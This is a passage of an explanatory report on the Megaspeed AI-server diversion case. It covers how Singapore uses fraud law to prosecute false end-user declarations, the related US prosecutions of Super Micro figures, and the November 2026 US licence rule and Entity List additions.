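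Police impounded Huang's passport because she was not based in Singapore. They then spent eight months investigating whether she had committed an offence. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that they had insufficient evidence to connect her with an offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They therefore gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from re-entering the country. She got her passport back on 26 February and left that day.

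The finding concerned Huang personally. It did not clear Megaspeed or establish that the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Police will find it difficult to question them, let alone bring them to court, unless they return or another country helps.

### The dispute over Super Micro's records

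Singapore blames part of the difficulty on missing evidence from Super Micro. The Ministry of Home Affairs said the company had provided "limited cooperation". On 7 July 2025, police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked the US authorities to help secure more cooperation. From September, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By November 2026 they had received little information or assistance.

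Super Micro rejects this account. A spokesperson said Megaspeed "is not, and has never been," its customer. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company said it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials, and had voluntarily provided information and engaged with all requests from Singapore. The wording about Singapore is weaker, because a company can engage with a request without fulfilling it. Nobody has published the requests or the replies, so an outsider cannot tell whether Super Micro withheld anything important.

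The denial that Megaspeed was a customer does not rule out that it obtained the servers through an intermediary. Singapore's ministry said that companies under investigation had bought the servers, but it did not say that Megaspeed bought any directly from Super Micro. If an intermediary placed the orders, Super Micro's records might still help police match a particular machine to where it ended up.

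The US departments did not address Singapore's complaint in their joint statement. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the FBI did not respond when The Straits Times asked about the complaint. The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and two others routed about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a Southeast Asian front company. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro, which faces no charge, describes itself as a victim of the scheme. Prosecutors with an open case are often reluctant to share evidence, which could explain the limited help, although the Justice Department has not said so.

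Despite missing records, Singapore charged people with lying to Super Micro. It brought the first charges in early 2025 and more in July 2026, after months of complaining about the company's cooperation. It could probably do so because a buyer keeps copies of what it told a supplier, and police had seized phones, computers and documents in Singapore. Police could not obtain evidence of a server's later movements in the same way.

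Much of that evidence would be in Malaysia, where Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix rents space in data centres. On 10 November 2026 the new trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, for lack of "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry, MITI, denied that it had ever cleared either company. It confirmed that Speedmatrix had brought its own servers and AI chips into Malaysia, and said it was checking with Customs whether any had since left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

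The same day, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request on the issue. But Singapore said in March 2025 that it had asked Malaysia for information about the servers. Both statements could be true if Singapore's police had asked their Malaysian counterparts informally, or if the request did not name Megaspeed. If the request was informal, Singapore may have had less right to Malaysian records than its public statements implied.

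Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Huang left the company on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit could show which machines are still in place, but investigators would also need Megaspeed's customer records to learn who has been using them. Auditors may also have to check new premises, because DayOne, a large data-centre operator, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the United States blacklisted it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

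## What does the case show about enforcing chip export controls?

Singapore does not enforce American chip controls, but its prosecutors have charged people with lying to suppliers that must follow those controls. Fraud law lets prosecutors bring these cases without proving where the servers ended up. They still have to prove that someone made a false statement, and the servers may be gone long before anyone appears in court. In November 2026 the United States adopted measures that apply before a shipment leaves, and these also affect Singapore companies that are not suspected of wrongdoing.

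### Which controls Singapore enforces

Singapore's own export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, covers weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Its control list follows those agreed by groups of supplier countries, such as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and related technology. Exporters need a permit from Singapore Customs to send listed goods abroad, and sometimes to move them through the country. The Act can also apply to unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that someone will use them in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

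The American limits on AI chips are not part of those agreed lists. The lists do include some high-performance computers, based on their speed at the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation rather than at the calculations most common in AI. A powerful AI server could therefore need a Singapore permit for reasons unrelated to the American rules. Whether any server in this case needed one depends on its model, which the police have not disclosed. None of the charges announced so far falls under the Act.

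Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs restated the wider policy on 12 November 2026. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It expects companies to take those controls into account in their international business, and it acts when a company breaks Singapore law by using fraud or dishonesty to evade them. A Singapore company that openly ignores an American rule may therefore break American law without breaking Singapore's.

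Singapore has good practical reasons for this policy. The United States has changed its chip rules several times since 2022, so a Singapore court enforcing them would have to keep up with another government's changes. China also has export controls, on rare earths among other things, and Singapore trades heavily with both countries. If it enforced one country's rules, it would have trouble explaining why it ignored the other's. To US officials, though, the policy can look like permission to evade the controls as long as nobody lies.

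### Talks with the United States

Singapore's ministers have changed their emphasis since the first charges. In March 2025 Shanmugam stressed that the investigation was independent. On 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in Canberra that Singapore was working closely with the United States on sharing information and "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). He repeated that Singapore does not enforce the American controls itself.

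Neither government has described the mechanism. American officials cannot search a company in Singapore on their own authority, so it would probably rely on agreed inspections, like the voluntary check at Megaspeed in June 2025, and on faster sharing of records. This would make the American rules much easier to enforce in Singapore without formally changing Singapore's policy.

The United States wants access to companies in Singapore, and the Singapore police want records that American suppliers hold. The prime minister said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and had not received all of it. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, declined to speculate about the Justice Department and the FBI, and said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after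 new AI chip controls* (2026). She had met the US deputy secretary of state, Chris Landau, and they agreed to keep lines of communication open.

Singapore may also change its own rules. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said on 27 November that the government was reviewing how to strengthen regulation and monitoring but was still studying possible measures, according to *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (Lim, 2026). It could require companies to declare the final user of every AI server that passes through Singapore. Prosecutors would then have a statement to check for falsehoods even if the supplier had not asked about the final user. Malaysia already requires permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips.

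### Fraud law as a tool against diversion

The American rules give suppliers a reason to ask who will use a server, and a buyer who answers dishonestly can be prosecuted for fraud in Singapore. Singapore therefore helps enforce the American controls without applying them. Its prosecutors do not have to prove that a server contained a controlled chip or reached China. They brought the first charges the day after the raids. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with two years for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

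Money-laundering law extends a fraud case to people who never spoke to the supplier, such as Shi Bingzhe. If the courts accept the prosecution's theory, companies in Singapore will have to think harder about how a reseller got its servers. Police can also freeze personal assets early, as they did with the S$55 million house. That should help deter offenders, because a trading company may have little money left to pay a fine by the time of a verdict.

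Fraud law cannot be used, however, when nobody lies, for example because the supplier asks no questions or the buyer says openly that it will resell the machines. It is also harder to apply when the supplier's own staff know the truth, as American prosecutors allege of a Super Micro co-founder in a separate case. A buyer could then argue that the supplier was not misled.

Suppliers are also unusual fraud victims, because a server manufacturer that has been paid in full may have little reason to draw attention to a sale that American regulators could question. A fraud case is harder to build without the alleged victim's records. Singapore says Super Micro's cooperation was limited, which the company disputes.

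Enforcement also seems to depend a great deal on where the evidence of the lie is. The companies that allegedly bought servers from Aperia International were within reach of Singapore's police. In the Megaspeed investigation, police needed foreign records to check what companies had declared, and ended up with too little evidence against Alice Huang. "We can't do investigations in other countries," Gan said when asked about the damage to Singapore's reputation.

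Prosecutions also come late. Li Ming allegedly made false statements in November 2023, and prosecutors first charged him 15 months later. They charged Shi 30 months after the first alleged server sale and 21 months after the last. Nvidia released a new generation of chips in the meantime, so whoever had the servers may have used them during their most valuable years before the alleged buyer appeared in court.

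Gan cites the investigation and the prosecutions as evidence of Singapore's determination to protect its reputation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security took a less favourable view in November 2026, when it put Singapore among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They could both be right, because prosecution may well deter a trader who lives and owns property in Singapore but is a much weaker threat to a company run from abroad. The six people still under investigation with Megaspeed have all stayed out of Singapore since February 2025. No court has yet ruled on the server charges, so even the effect on local traders is a guess.

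### What American prosecutors have to prove

American prosecutors can charge people with the diversion itself. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* lists three counts against each man. Conspiring to violate export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two counts, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, carry up to five years each.

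The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about US$2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their end-user, and that the defendants arranged for servers to go on to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice, the US$2.5 billion is what the company spent on servers, though press reports often treat the full amount as diverted. The department's only figure for servers sent to China is at least US$510 million, for a few weeks in April and May 2025.

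The alleged lie in the American case closely resembles the one in the Singapore charges, but prosecutors in New York have to show that the defendants agreed to send controlled servers to China without a licence and knew this was unlawful. A Singapore trial over the same purchases could concentrate on what the buyer told the supplier. Confusion about changing rules is therefore likely to be a better defence in New York than in Singapore. The main charge carries the same maximum sentence in both places.

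American investigators also have more power over an American supplier. Super Micro has disclosed a grand jury subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence, about Liaw's indictment and its own compliance programme. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company has also disclosed demands from the securities regulator and the Bureau of Industry and Security. A court can punish a company that ignores a subpoena, whereas Singapore's police could only ask for Super Micro's records.

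That subpoena also delayed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer told the court in June that the company's response could produce documents material to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. An investigation by Super Micro's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

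Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. The American case has produced a conviction before the Singapore one, but through a plea deal, so no jury has yet weighed the evidence.

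The US Departments of Commerce and Justice said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Singapore charged five people and six companies over roughly the same period. That is not obviously a worse record for a country of about six million people. Proving diversion is also hard for US authorities. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, before Singapore did, but no criminal charge against the company had been reported by late November 2026.

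### The licence rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts sales to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as someone reports the transaction. Suppliers can therefore equip an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore without a licence, but they need one to equip a Singapore-owned competitor's.

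If the rule had applied in 2024, a supplier such as Dell would have needed a licence before shipping servers with covered chips to a Singapore buyer. The rule also covers transfers within each of the five countries, so a sale like the alleged ones from Aperia International to Shi's companies could have needed a second licence. American officials would have had two chances to ask about the user before the servers left Singapore. A buyer could still lie to them or order through a country not on the list, though the rule allows the commerce secretary to add more countries.

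The rule also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 95 typical servers. A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. The rule exempts systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media.

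This second part probably matters more for servers already in Malaysia. Investigators there will now have to ask who is using the machines remotely, as well as whether any have left the country.

The rule is interim, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The bureau has also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and further licence requirements. If the bureau accused Singapore of this, the government would presumably point to its prosecutions, so the CAD's case has diplomatic value beyond any sentence the court imposes. The government is asking local companies how the rule affects them and discussing with the US how legitimate businesses can keep getting chips. Even before the rule came out, analysts thought the Megaspeed affair could slow business for Singapore companies, according to CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room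 in chips space* (2026).

### Megaspeed and the Entity List

On 23 November the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, with publication due two days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that the answer is no. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the names and locations in the notice:

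| Country in the notice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd.; Swiftdata Pte. Ltd.; Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd; MSFusion Sdn. Bhd.; PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. |

The notice places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" normally denotes an Indonesian company. Apex is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, although The Straits Times and others describe all six additions as companies related to Megaspeed. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to protect its rights.

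A listing requires far less proof than a prosecution. A committee of officials from several departments decides without a trial and does not have to consult the companies first. In the notice for this case, it cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had taken place. The lower standard lets the Americans act while a criminal investigation is still open, but they may punish a company that has done nothing wrong. A listing also does not recover servers that a company already has.

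No public evidence shows that the CAD's prosecutions prompted either of these measures, though the Singapore case may have added to general concern about Southeast Asia. None of the six companies charged in Singapore is on the new list of seven. The bureau's summary of the licence rule cites the risk of diversion in five countries, including Brazil, and does not mention the Singapore charges. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, gives more immediate reasons. The Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping.

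News reports in November also said that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore. Gan said on 27 November that Singapore had not confirmed this. A pause would be understandable while suppliers work out which sales need a licence. But the rule does not ban shipments to Singapore, and American-owned companies there can still buy without a licence.
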